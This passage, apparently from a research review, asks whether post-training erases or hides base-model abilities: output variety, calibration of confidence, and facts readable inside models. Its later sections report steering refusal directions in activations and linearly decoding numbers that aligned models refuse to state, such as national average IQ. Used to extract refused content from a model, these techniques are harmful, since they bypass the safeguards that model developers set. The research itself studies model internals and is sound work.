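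The ranking can still contain a lot of information. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for a random US state, a rule that kept exactly the right number of top-ranked tokens at each step produced full variety and no invalid answers, so the model still ranked the valid tokens above the rest. The same rule worked less well for sequences of random digits.

Preferences are also only part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues followed a 70B Tülu model through its training and measured how much its poems differed in meaning. Out of a maximum of 100 percent, the base model scored 45.4 percent, falling to 20.8 percent after SFT and 10.8 percent after DPO. The larger drop came during SFT, before any training on preferences. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) suggest that variety falls during SFT because the model picks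 up the narrow range of its training examples. When they fine-tuned models on stories with fewer topics, the models' own stories covered fewer topics too.

### Asking for several answers at once

In verbalized sampling, described in the paper of the same name by Zhang and colleagues, the user asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of a single joke. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time.

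With this prompt, the Tülu model's poems scored about 30 percent for variety after DPO, two thirds of the base model's score. They had scored about the same after SFT, so preference training hardly reduced the variety that the prompt could bring out. By this measure, DPO suppressed variety rather than eliminating it. The prompt restored only part of the variety that disappeared during SFT, although poems that strayed from the task may have inflated the base model's score.

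Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from the list rather than the probabilities. A model that writes five jokes in one reply can avoid repeating itself, as the aligned models did with ten numbers. When people rated how much two jokes differed, on a scale from 1 to 4, the average was 1.83 for separate requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. The probabilities made more difference for poems, where the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no consistent advantage over simply asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o reached 92.8 percent coverage with the plain request and 87.2 percent with verbalized sampling. For an 8B Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 93.8 percent.

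Prompting also doesn't fully restore variety, and the remaining gap with base models differs from model to model. Springer and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters on stories beginning "Once upon a time". Asking aligned models for several different stories at once increased variety, but not to the base models' level. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger aligned models wrote less varied stories under ordinary prompting.

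### Putting pretrained layers back

In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) changed an aligned model's weights without any training by replacing a block of its layers with the same layers from its base model. To choose the block, they asked for a random digit or letter within a given range and picked the block that gave the most varied answers while still mostly obeying the request. In Llama 3.1 8B, they chose layers 12 to 17, near the middle of the network.

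Across three families of models, the method increased the variety of jokes, poems and stories by an average of 42.5 percent, while quality as judged by another model fell by 2.1 percent. On questions with many correct answers, the restored Llama model found 46.1 percent of them in 128 attempts, compared with 20.4 percent for the aligned model. Precision, the share of answers that were correct, fell only from 98.6 to 96.8 percent. For example, when asked eight times to name a US national park, the aligned model named Yellowstone every time, while the restored model named eight different parks.

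The choice of layers mattered. Replacing the first six layers of Llama left coverage at 20.1 percent. Replacing the last six raised it to only 27.4 percent and lowered precision to 90.1 percent.

This experiment shows where much of the collapse arises, but it is weak evidence that the aligned model had kept the variety, because the base model's layers might supply what alignment had erased. It does show that the remaining aligned layers can still produce varied answers, and that a model can follow instructions with less collapse.

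Springer and colleagues intervened earlier, in pretraining. They added short descriptive tags, such as a topic, a place or the names of characters, to the training documents. SFT then trained the model to write answers that matched given tags, but not to choose the tags. When the model answered a question, it first wrote its own tags and then an answer to fit them. Its choice of subject therefore stayed close to what it had learned in pretraining.

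The researchers scored stories by entropy, which is higher when features such as setting and genre are less predictable. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, the score was 8.56 for an ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 after training with tags. The tags thus prevented about 85 percent of the drop, but they don't restore variety that has already been lost. When the tags were added only during SFT, variety stayed close to the level after ordinary SFT. The researchers conclude that post-training alone cannot recover the variety that tagged pretraining preserves, but they tested only one way of recovering it.

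### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

A model can describe how its answers should be distributed and still fail to produce them in those proportions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction affected which answer it gave but did not produce the requested proportions.

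The error measure was total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have no outcomes in common. Eight prompts that asked for one draw per call had average errors of 0.43 to 0.52, even with examples or step-by-step reasoning. Two prompts that asked for the whole distribution in a single reply reduced the error to 0.03. Raising the temperature could not fix the problem, because on some targets the top answer's logit was more than 14 above the next. A 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allowed at most 2.

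Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found the same split in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For a coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time, the model gave "heads" a probability of 67.8 percent. Yet it correctly stated the type and parameters of at least 90 percent of the target distributions for five of six distribution types.

These correct descriptions are less impressive than they seem, because the prompts had already specified the distributions. A model can repeat "70 percent" without being able to use it. The small Qwen model also did badly when verbalized sampling required it to write probabilities for individual outcomes, with a median error of 0.71.

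Opinion surveys provide a better test because the model has to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues used 100 questions from the Pew Research Center. GPT-4o's average error was 0.22 when it estimated how the public had answered, and 0.46 when it answered as 100 simulated respondents in separate calls. GPT-4o thus had information about the spread of opinion that its individual answers did not reflect.

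Alignment explains only part of the failure to draw. Across five stated targets, average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 between the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. It also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, whose developers describe SFT but no RLHF. But the base models were good only at the simpler targets. On the two uneven targets with five options, their errors were between 0.30 and 0.37, little better than the 0.40 and 0.30 they would have got by picking all five options equally often. The base models therefore had little ability to follow those two targets for alignment to remove.

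Whether the ability to draw at random counts as retained depends on how the model is allowed to show it. The program that runs GPT-4o already chooses each token at random, and it could also read the percentages that GPT-4o writes down and draw from those. The combined system would produce suitably varied answers without new training. But GPT-4o's own token probabilities would still be wrong, and none of the eight prompts for single draws corrected them. A correct description is therefore evidence that the model retained the knowledge, but not that it retained the ability to draw.

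Training can improve the draws. Arabi and colleagues had the model answer each request many times and rewarded answers that appeared less often than the target required. This removed 79 percent of the error on most of the training targets, but only 36 percent on types of distribution the model had not practiced. The best method without training, a temperature tuned separately for each target, removed 19 percent. The training took 600 updates with 256 sampled answers each, far more than the five updates that restored reasoning in Sheikh's models. This much training could have taught the skill instead of uncovering it, especially since the gains were smaller on unfamiliar distributions.

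### Restored variety or added spread

A model's answers can become more varied without returning to the base model's distribution. In the fruit example, a prompt that made the model name all four fruits equally often would produce even more variety than the base model had. The total variation distance from the base distribution would fall from 0.32 for the collapsed model to 0.20, but only because almost any added spread would bring a collapsed model closer to the base.

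Most of the scores for poems and stories measure only how varied the outputs are. Zhang and colleagues offer somewhat stronger evidence for verbalized sampling. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list US states with probabilities, then compared the average probabilities with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a large public collection of training text. The two distributions were close, whereas direct requests mostly produced a few states such as California and Texas. This suggests that the prompt drew on something learned in pretraining, although Claude's base model is not public and RedPajama is only a stand-in for its training data.

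Jang and colleagues tested more directly whether added variety has the right structure. They shuffled the answer options and reworded the survey questions between calls, which lowered GPT-4o's error from 0.46 to 0.36. Random noise could have caused some of that drop, but the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, with the correlation across questions rising from 0.57 to 0.68. In a similar test on Qwen3-8B, the distance between the simulated answers and the distribution the model described when asked fell from 0.51 to 0.29. The answers were farther from an even spread, at a distance of 0.36. The added variety therefore had some of the right structure, though the Qwen3-8B test compared the answers with the aligned model's own description and not with its base model.

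The evidence from changed weights is weaker on this point. Zhang, Wang and Soh compared their restored models with the aligned ones, and Springer and colleagues compared the amount of variety with the base model's. Neither comparison shows whether the same answers returned in the same proportions. For a question with a short list of valid answers, researchers could compare the probability of each answer before alignment, after it and after the attempted recovery. A close match between the first and last would show that the attempt recovered the base model's distribution, though that distribution may not be the most useful one. Someone who asks for a random US state wants each of the fifty to be equally likely, but a base model will tend to favor the states that people write about most.

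## Calibration of confidence after RLHF

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Base models tend to be better calibrated than the aligned models made from them, even when accuracy is about the same. When a question has only one right answer, training that concentrates a model's probability raises its confidence in whichever answer it favors, right or wrong. Someone who uses that confidence to decide which answers to check will then check too few. Many methods improve calibration, but most of them train on questions with known answers, so a repaired model may have learned a new way of assigning confidence instead of regaining the base model's.

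### Expected calibration error

On a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence is usually the probability it gives to the letter of its chosen option, relative to the other letters. For free-form answers, researchers often use the average probability of the answer's tokens. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. The tester sorts N answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and computes

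ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

where |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. The table works this out for ten invented answers.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 2 | 55% | 1 of 2 | 0.2 × 0.050 = 0.010 |
| 70–80% | 3 | 75% | 2 of 3 | 0.3 × 0.083 = 0.025 |
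| 90–100% | 5 | 95% | 3 of 5 | 0.5 × 0.350 = 0.175 |

The error is 0.21, and most of it comes from the answers the model was surest of.

A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that guesses at random among four options with 25 percent confidence has an error of zero. Many papers therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A lower score is better, and a model can lower it by being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

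### GPT-4 and the stages of training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the problem widely known. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after post-training. These figures cover the model's confidence in all four options, whereas most later papers count only the chosen one. For one Tülu model, Xiao and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.195 on the chosen options and 0.095 across all of them, so GPT-4's errors are not directly comparable with the larger ones in later papers.

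Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested seven pairs of base and aligned Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The base models had calibration errors between 0.02 and 0.07, and the aligned ones between 0.33 and 0.66. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the error rose from 0.02 to 0.53, while accuracy fell only from 42.4 to 39.8 percent. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the models' average confidence rose from around 40 percent to over 90 percent without much improvement in accuracy.

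*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to find which training stage harms calibration, attributed most of the harm to instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers. The researchers trained LLaMA 7B on two instruction datasets. Both hurt calibration, and the machine-written Alpaca data did more harm than the more varied answers that volunteers wrote for OpenAssistant. Three passes of RLHF after the Alpaca training caused no significant further damage. But this was a mild test of RLHF, because the researchers used a LoRA adapter for that stage, and in the same paper adapters also limited the damage from instruction tuning.

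Later measurements show that preference training can considerably harm calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang et al., 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions after successive stages of post-training. The calibration error was 0.149 after SFT, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang et al., 2026) found a smaller overall rise in OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA, from 0.163 to 0.196 to 0.212, and the base model was better calibrated. Overconfidence is thus an effect of post-training in general, and how much each stage contributes depends on the model and the training recipe.

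### Confidence that a model states in words

A model can also state its confidence, for example by writing "9 out of 10" after an answer. That rating is generated text, and it may not match the probabilities the model assigned to the answer.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attributed models' stated overconfidence to a bias in reward models. They took pairs of identical answers and added a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when raters had rejected the answer. Training against such a reward model teaches the language model to claim high confidence whatever it answers. On a test of common sense, the language models in the study gave a range of confidence ratings before RLHF, but mostly ratings near the top of the scale afterwards.

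The researchers tried two remedies. They retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, or they kept the reward model and corrected its score during RLHF:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the reward for the answer without its rating, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point below average loses 0.8 points if the stated confidence is 90 percent, and gains 0.8 if it is 10 percent. Retraining the reward model lowered the calibration error of Llama 3 8B by 6.4 points on GSM8K compared with ordinary RLHF, and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Both remedies prevent the loss of calibration during training, so they don't show whether a finished model could regain it.

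Later results from Tan and colleagues complicate the account. In OLMo 2 7B, the calibration of stated confidence improved from one training stage to the next, while the calibration of token probabilities worsened.

| OLMo 2 7B after | ECE of token probabilities | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.163 | 0.300 |
| DPO | 0.196 | 0.227 |
| Verifiable rewards | 0.212 | 0.205 |

Tan and colleagues suggest that stated confidence depends heavily on how well a model follows instructions, which could explain the improvement. Whatever the reason, we can infer little about one kind of confidence from a repair to the other.

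Xiao and colleagues propose a different cause for the miscalibrated probabilities, which they call preference collapse. If 60 percent of raters prefer one answer to another, a model that matched the raters would give the preferred answer 60 percent of the two answers' combined probability. RLHF and DPO typically push that share higher. The researchers argue that this tendency to favor one answer carries over to multiple-choice options. Preference collapse can't explain the overconfidence that appears after SFT, before any training on preferences.

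The question of loss or suppression is also clearer for probabilities than for stated confidence. A base model may not follow a request to rate its own confidence, so there is often no earlier rating to compare with. The rest of this section is about probabilities.

### What a single temperature can repair

A common and simple repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by the same number τ before the softmax:

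p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

The tester chooses the temperature τ that makes the correct answers to a set of labeled questions most probable. A τ above 1 lowers the model's confidence. The option with the highest logit remains the most probable at every temperature, so accuracy doesn't change.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, so it can't add information about which answers are more likely to be correct. If it repairs the aligned model's confidence scores, the logits must still contain the ranking of the options and some information about how far apart they should be. Suppose a base model answers two yes-or-no questions with 90 and 70 percent confidence, and alignment doubles every logit. Confidence rises to 98.8 and 84.5 percent, and a temperature of 2 restores the original values exactly.

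Uneven changes are harder to undo. In the next example, the model answers equal numbers of yes-or-no questions on chemistry and history, and alignment raises its confidence to the same level on both.

| Subject | Share correct | Base confidence | Aligned confidence | At temperature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 90% | 90% | 98.8% | 75% |
| History | 60% | 60% | 98.8% | 75% |

At a temperature of 4, the ECE is zero because the model's confidence matches its 75 percent accuracy across all the questions. But the user can no longer tell that the chemistry answers are more reliable, and no temperature can restore that difference. The Brier score reflects this loss. It is 0.165 for the base model, 0.244 for the aligned model and 0.188 for the aligned model after the temperature change. Changing the temperature also can't help if alignment has moved a wrong option to the top.

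Real models fall between these two examples. Xiao and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of four aligned models, which removed between 42 and 60 percent of the calibration error on similar questions. But a temperature often fails on data unlike the data used to fit it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, fitted temperatures for the same four models on Alpaca's general instructions and tested them on multiple-choice questions. The error fell for two models and rose for the other two, from 0.178 to 0.251 for Tülu. If alignment had multiplied every logit by the same number, one temperature per model would have worked on all data.

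### Repairs that train on correct answers

A more flexible repair sets a separate temperature for every token. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, trained one extra network layer to predict it from the model's last hidden state, using instructions and answers unrelated to the tests. The training raised the probability of the model's top token when that token was correct, and pushed the probabilities towards an even spread when it was wrong. The temperature can differ between subjects such as chemistry and history, but it never changes the order of the tokens.

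For Llama 2 7B Chat, this lowered the calibration error on MMLU from 0.298 to 0.125, while a single temperature lowered it only to 0.270. The hidden states must therefore contain some information about which answers are reliable. On TruthfulQA, the calibration error fell by more, from 0.507 to 0.197, but the Brier score was still 0.264. The model was right on 32 percent of those questions, so giving every answer 32 percent confidence would have produced a better Brier score, 0.218.

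Xiao and colleagues instead used an adapter to change the behavior of four aligned models. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning went through 3,000 multiple-choice questions, labeled with the correct letters, five times. It lowered the models' calibration error from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065, and accuracy rose slightly. Calibration error also fell in all four models on a science test not used in training.

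They also describe when such a repair should be possible without losing accuracy. Let a* be the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model could reach, given the current state of the technology. A model with accuracy a below a* is in the "calibratable" regime, where zero error is possible at the same accuracy. Above a*, in the "non-calibratable" regime, some error is unavoidable, because by definition no perfectly calibrated model is that accurate. In both regimes, a suitably trained model can keep its error within

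2 · |a* − a|

If a* is 60 percent, a model that is right 55 percent of the time could have zero error, but one that is right 65 percent of the time could not.

The aligned models appear to be in the first regime, since fine-tuning reduced their calibration error without lowering their accuracy. When the researchers also trained Tülu on the text of the questions, its accuracy on similar questions rose from 62 to 83 percent, but its calibration error stayed at 0.090 even with an added penalty for miscalibration. The theory is hard to apply in advance because no one knows how to calculate a* for a real model. It also shows only that a calibrated model with the same accuracy can exist, and it holds whether the calibration comes from the base model or from the 3,000 labeled questions.

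The fine-tuning may not be dependable. In a follow-up, Jin and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, applied it to the same four models with 2,000 training questions and larger batches, and the error on similar questions was about 0.24 for all four.

Their own method, CALM, is meant to keep a model calibrated on unfamiliar data. One part of the training adjusts the logits with a multiplier and a shift for each token in the vocabulary, to make the model's predictions on held-out questions as uncertain as possible. The other part trains the model's weights so that it still answers correctly under those adjustments. The table shows the error on multiple-choice questions when each method used only Alpaca.

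| Model | Aligned | One temperature | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | CALM | Change in accuracy with CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 | −2.4 points |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 | +0.3 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 | −0.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 | −8.2 points |

CALM had the lowest error for three of the four models, but it greatly reduced Mistral's accuracy. The results for Tülu and Mistral also varied noticeably between runs. When the training and test questions came from the same source, a single temperature beat CALM on all four models.

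CALM is weak evidence that the base model's calibration survived alignment. It rewards uncertainty in general, regardless of what the base model was unsure about, and its per-token shifts can change the order of the options. Calibration-aware fine-tuning is also weak evidence, because it trained each model on 15,000 examples, counting repeats, and the models could have learned a new calibration from that many. By comparison, 160 worked solutions were enough to restore reasoning in Sheikh's models.

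### Recovering the base model's confidence

Methods that use no correct answers provide a better test, because they can't teach a model which of its answers are right. Luo and colleagues fitted a temperature that brought the aligned model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's, using only questions on which both models chose the same option. When the models disagree, the base model gives the aligned model's choice a low probability because it ranks another option higher, and fitting to such cases can raise the temperature without limit.

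For Gemma 3 12B, this method lowered the average error on MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086. A temperature fitted to a small set of labeled answers reached 0.097, so the labels were not essential. However, the method also worked on GPT-4o with the base version of Gemma as the reference, lowering the error on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070. Gemma can't have restored GPT-4o's own earlier confidence. The result instead shows that GPT-4o's probabilities were mainly too extreme, and that an outside reference could supply the temperature needed to correct them.

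Tan and colleagues came closer to testing recovery itself. For each token of an aligned model's answer, they recorded the model's final hidden state, h_p, and the base model's hidden state for the same text, h_b. They then trained a matrix W and a vector b so that

W·h_p + b ≈ h_b

The base model's output layer turned the projected hidden states into probabilities, and their average over the answer was the new confidence. Once trained, the projection needs only the aligned model's hidden states and the base model's output layer. The table gives the errors for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The base model column shows the error when the full base model scores the aligned model's answers.

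| Test | Aligned model | Projection | Base model | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.249 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.313 | 0.296 | 0.091 |

On Natural Questions and SQuAD, two other sets of factual questions, the base model was badly calibrated, and the projection had almost the same error. A method that recovers the base model's confidence should reproduce its faults as well as its strengths. The labeled temperature reached a much lower error than the base model on these two tests, so there it must have produced a new calibration instead of recovering the old one.

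Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training does not entirely erase the information. The main objection is that the projection W, which has nearly 17 million entries for this model, is large enough that it might have learned to predict the base model's confidence from other clues, such as how obscure a topic is. When the researchers trained W on one set of questions and tested it on another, its average error was practically the same as on familiar data, while the error of a labeled temperature rose by 0.089. This is evidence that W did not merely fit the training questions. Still, like a probe, the projection shows that the information is there, but the aligned model still answers with its own inflated probabilities.

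Hu and colleagues changed those probabilities without training by blending the weights of the base and aligned models. A blend of Llama 3.1 8B with 70 percent of the weight on the aligned model had a calibration error of 0.065 on GPQA, compared with 0.320 for the aligned model, and was more accurate than either original model. This method has the same limitation as putting pretrained layers back to restore variety, because the base model's weights may supply what the aligned model had lost. Blending can also bring back unwanted behavior, and toxicity rose as the weights moved towards the base model.

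On short factual questions, the evidence favors suppression, because the aligned model still contains much of the information behind the base model's confidence, even though its output is overconfident. For reasoning models, the base model may not be a good standard. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested five Qwen3 models on five datasets and used the base models to score the trained models' answers. These scores were a worse guide than self-consistency, the share of a model's own repeated answers that agree. One possible reason is that a base model assigns high probability to an answer that follows a long argument for it, whether or not the argument is sound.

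## Facts readable inside a model that does not state them

Tan and colleagues trained a projection that could read a base model's confidence from an aligned model's internal activity, although the aligned model's answers stayed overconfident. Other researchers have looked for facts in a similar way. When an aligned model answers wrongly or refuses to answer, its activity may still distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones. That would be evidence that the model has not lost the fact, but weaker evidence than getting the model to give the right answer, because researchers may be able to read information that the model never uses.

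### Training a probe at each layer

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. After each layer, the model holds a vector for every token, which in this model consists of 4,096 numbers. To train a probe for truth, a researcher runs a few hundred labeled statements through the model and records the vector at one layer and one position, often the last token. The probe then computes

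p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the recorded vector and σ converts any number into a probability. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b that make the correct labels most probable. If the probe has to predict a number instead, it can be a linear regression. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, use weights of

w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

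where each row of A is the vector for one example, y lists the numbers to predict, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The researcher trains a separate probe for every layer, which shows where in the network the information becomes readable.

With 4,096 weights and a few hundred examples, a probe can usually fit its training labels perfectly even if the labels are random, so only its score on new examples counts as evidence. The researcher should also choose the layer using data separate from the test set, because the best test score among 32 layers will be partly due to luck.

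### Reusing the base model's probe

A new probe trained on the aligned model can show that the information is there now, but post-training may have put it there. A probe trained on the base model and applied unchanged to the aligned model is stronger evidence, because it was never fitted to the aligned model's activations. If it still works, the aligned model represents the property in much the same way as the base model did. If it fails, the information may have disappeared or changed form, and a new probe can help tell which.

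Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, one instruction-tuned and one fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC, the chance that a random unsafe request scores higher than a random safe one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

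Geometry partly explains this. If the difference between two groups rotates by an angle θ, a fraction cos θ of its length still lies along the old direction. At 35 degrees, that fraction is 82 percent. A large change in activity can therefore leave information readable, much as the facts in Palit's experiments stayed readable after a large common shift.

A transferred probe may be detecting only the wording of the request, which is the same for both models. To check this, Tsatsos compared the probes with a classifier given only the text. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on a test whose safe requests contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. On a second set of requests, their AUC was 0.03 to 0.20 higher, and they flagged 29 to 42 percent of the benign requests that sounded harmful.

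### What stays in place after post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained models on facts, truth, refusal and confidence. To find where a model stores facts, they used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the false statement through the model, replaced its activity at one layer and one token with the activity from the true statement, and measured

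log [ P("TRUE") / P("FALSE") ]

for the model's verdict. A high value means that this location carries information that affects the verdict. Repeating the test at every layer and token produces a map of the network.

The maps for Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version had correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. Mistral 7B gave similar results, apart from one set on which the fine-tuned model answered too poorly for the method to work. When the researchers moved activity between models, the base model's activity almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

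The truth probe was the difference between a model's average activity on true statements and on false ones. It was trained on five sets of statements and tested on a sixth, so it couldn't have learned the tested facts from its labels. The table shows how often each probe correctly classified statements from the activity of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Statements about | Probe from the instruct model | Probe from the base model |
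|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors' home countries | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The truth direction also affects the model's output. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction flipped the instruct model's verdicts between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as using the instruct model's own.

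Du and colleagues calculated a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, and this direction changed. They added it to the models' activity on harmless requests and counted how often the models then refused.

| Model | Unchanged | Own refusal direction added | Base model's direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
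| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |

The SFT model is an exception, and the researchers suggest that it may be easier to push into refusing. In the other three models, post-training seems to have created much of the refusal mechanism. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is the only one of these three whose representation of truth the researchers also tested, and it stayed in place.

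To study confidence, Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which make a model more or less certain without changing which token it ranks first, much like a temperature setting. In each base model, eight to ten of the ten clearest entropy neurons were still in the top ten after post-training, with similar weights. They conclude that these neurons don't explain why aligned models are overconfident. But they compared the neurons' weights, not how strongly the neurons fire, so the same neurons could still behave differently after post-training.

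These results fit the view that alignment adds new behavior without erasing facts. However, the maps and probes cover kinds of statement that the models mostly handled well, and the averages could hide the loss of individual facts. The probes also judged statements that already contained an answer, so a model whose activity marks "Tungsten has the symbol W" as true may still be unable to produce "W" when asked for the symbol.

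### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this difference between recognizing an answer and producing it. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a scoring method S, which gives each possible answer a number. For a question q, with correct answers a and plausible wrong answers ã,

K = the share of all pairs (a, ã) for which S(q, a) > S(q, ã)

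An external scoring method can use only the probabilities of the model's output tokens, while an internal one can also use the model's internal activity. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by more than chance would explain.

The example question is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

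| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

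Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model usually writes "BMW", and it can't distinguish "Volvo Buses" from "BMW Group" even when asked to judge each answer. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

The full test used three instruction-tuned models and about 1,700 questions on marriages, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe found more knowledge than any external method for every model and every type of question. The gap averaged 40 percent, from 14 percent for Llama 3 8B to 57 percent for Gemma. The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. On 9 percent of the questions, the model never wrote the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. Repeated sampling, one of the simplest recovery tests, can therefore miss a fact even after 1,000 attempts.

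Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions to keep the probe from supplying its own knowledge. They removed overlapping facts from the training questions, and they took the wrong answers from the model's own output so that the probe couldn't succeed by rejecting absurd ones. They also trained mainly on questions the model could answer, which pushed the probe to compare answers instead of detecting whether the model was unsure. However, every correct answer in the training data matched the dataset's wording, while the wrong ones were high-temperature samples. The probe may therefore have partly learned to recognize standard wording, which would help it pick out correct answers that the researchers had added by hand.

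The study included no base models, so it doesn't show whether alignment hid the knowledge. The researchers suggest that training data, training methods or architecture could explain why the gap differs between models. Measuring how much alignment contributes would require comparing the gap in a base model with the gap in its aligned version.

### Numbers that a model refuses to estimate

Shrivastava and Holtzman compared base and aligned models on questions the aligned ones usually refuse. They asked two Gemma 2 models and Yi 6B for numbers such as a country's average IQ or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. Many of these quantities have no reliable true value, so the probe had to predict the number the model gives when it does answer, whether or not that number is right.

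The researchers gave the probe only the model's activity on a neutral sentence, "This document describes", followed by the name of the country, occupation or person. For the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the predicted and actual answers was around 0.7 for most attributes and above 0.9 for some. The smaller models did worse, though many of their correlations were around 0.6. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers report results from the layer that scored best on the evaluation data.

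The base models answered the same questions without refusing, and probes trained on them worked about as well on the aligned models for many attributes, especially those of countries. These probes often failed for political figures and invented names, but probes trained on the aligned models also tended to do badly on those. So at least some of what the aligned models refuse to state is still represented as it was before post-training.

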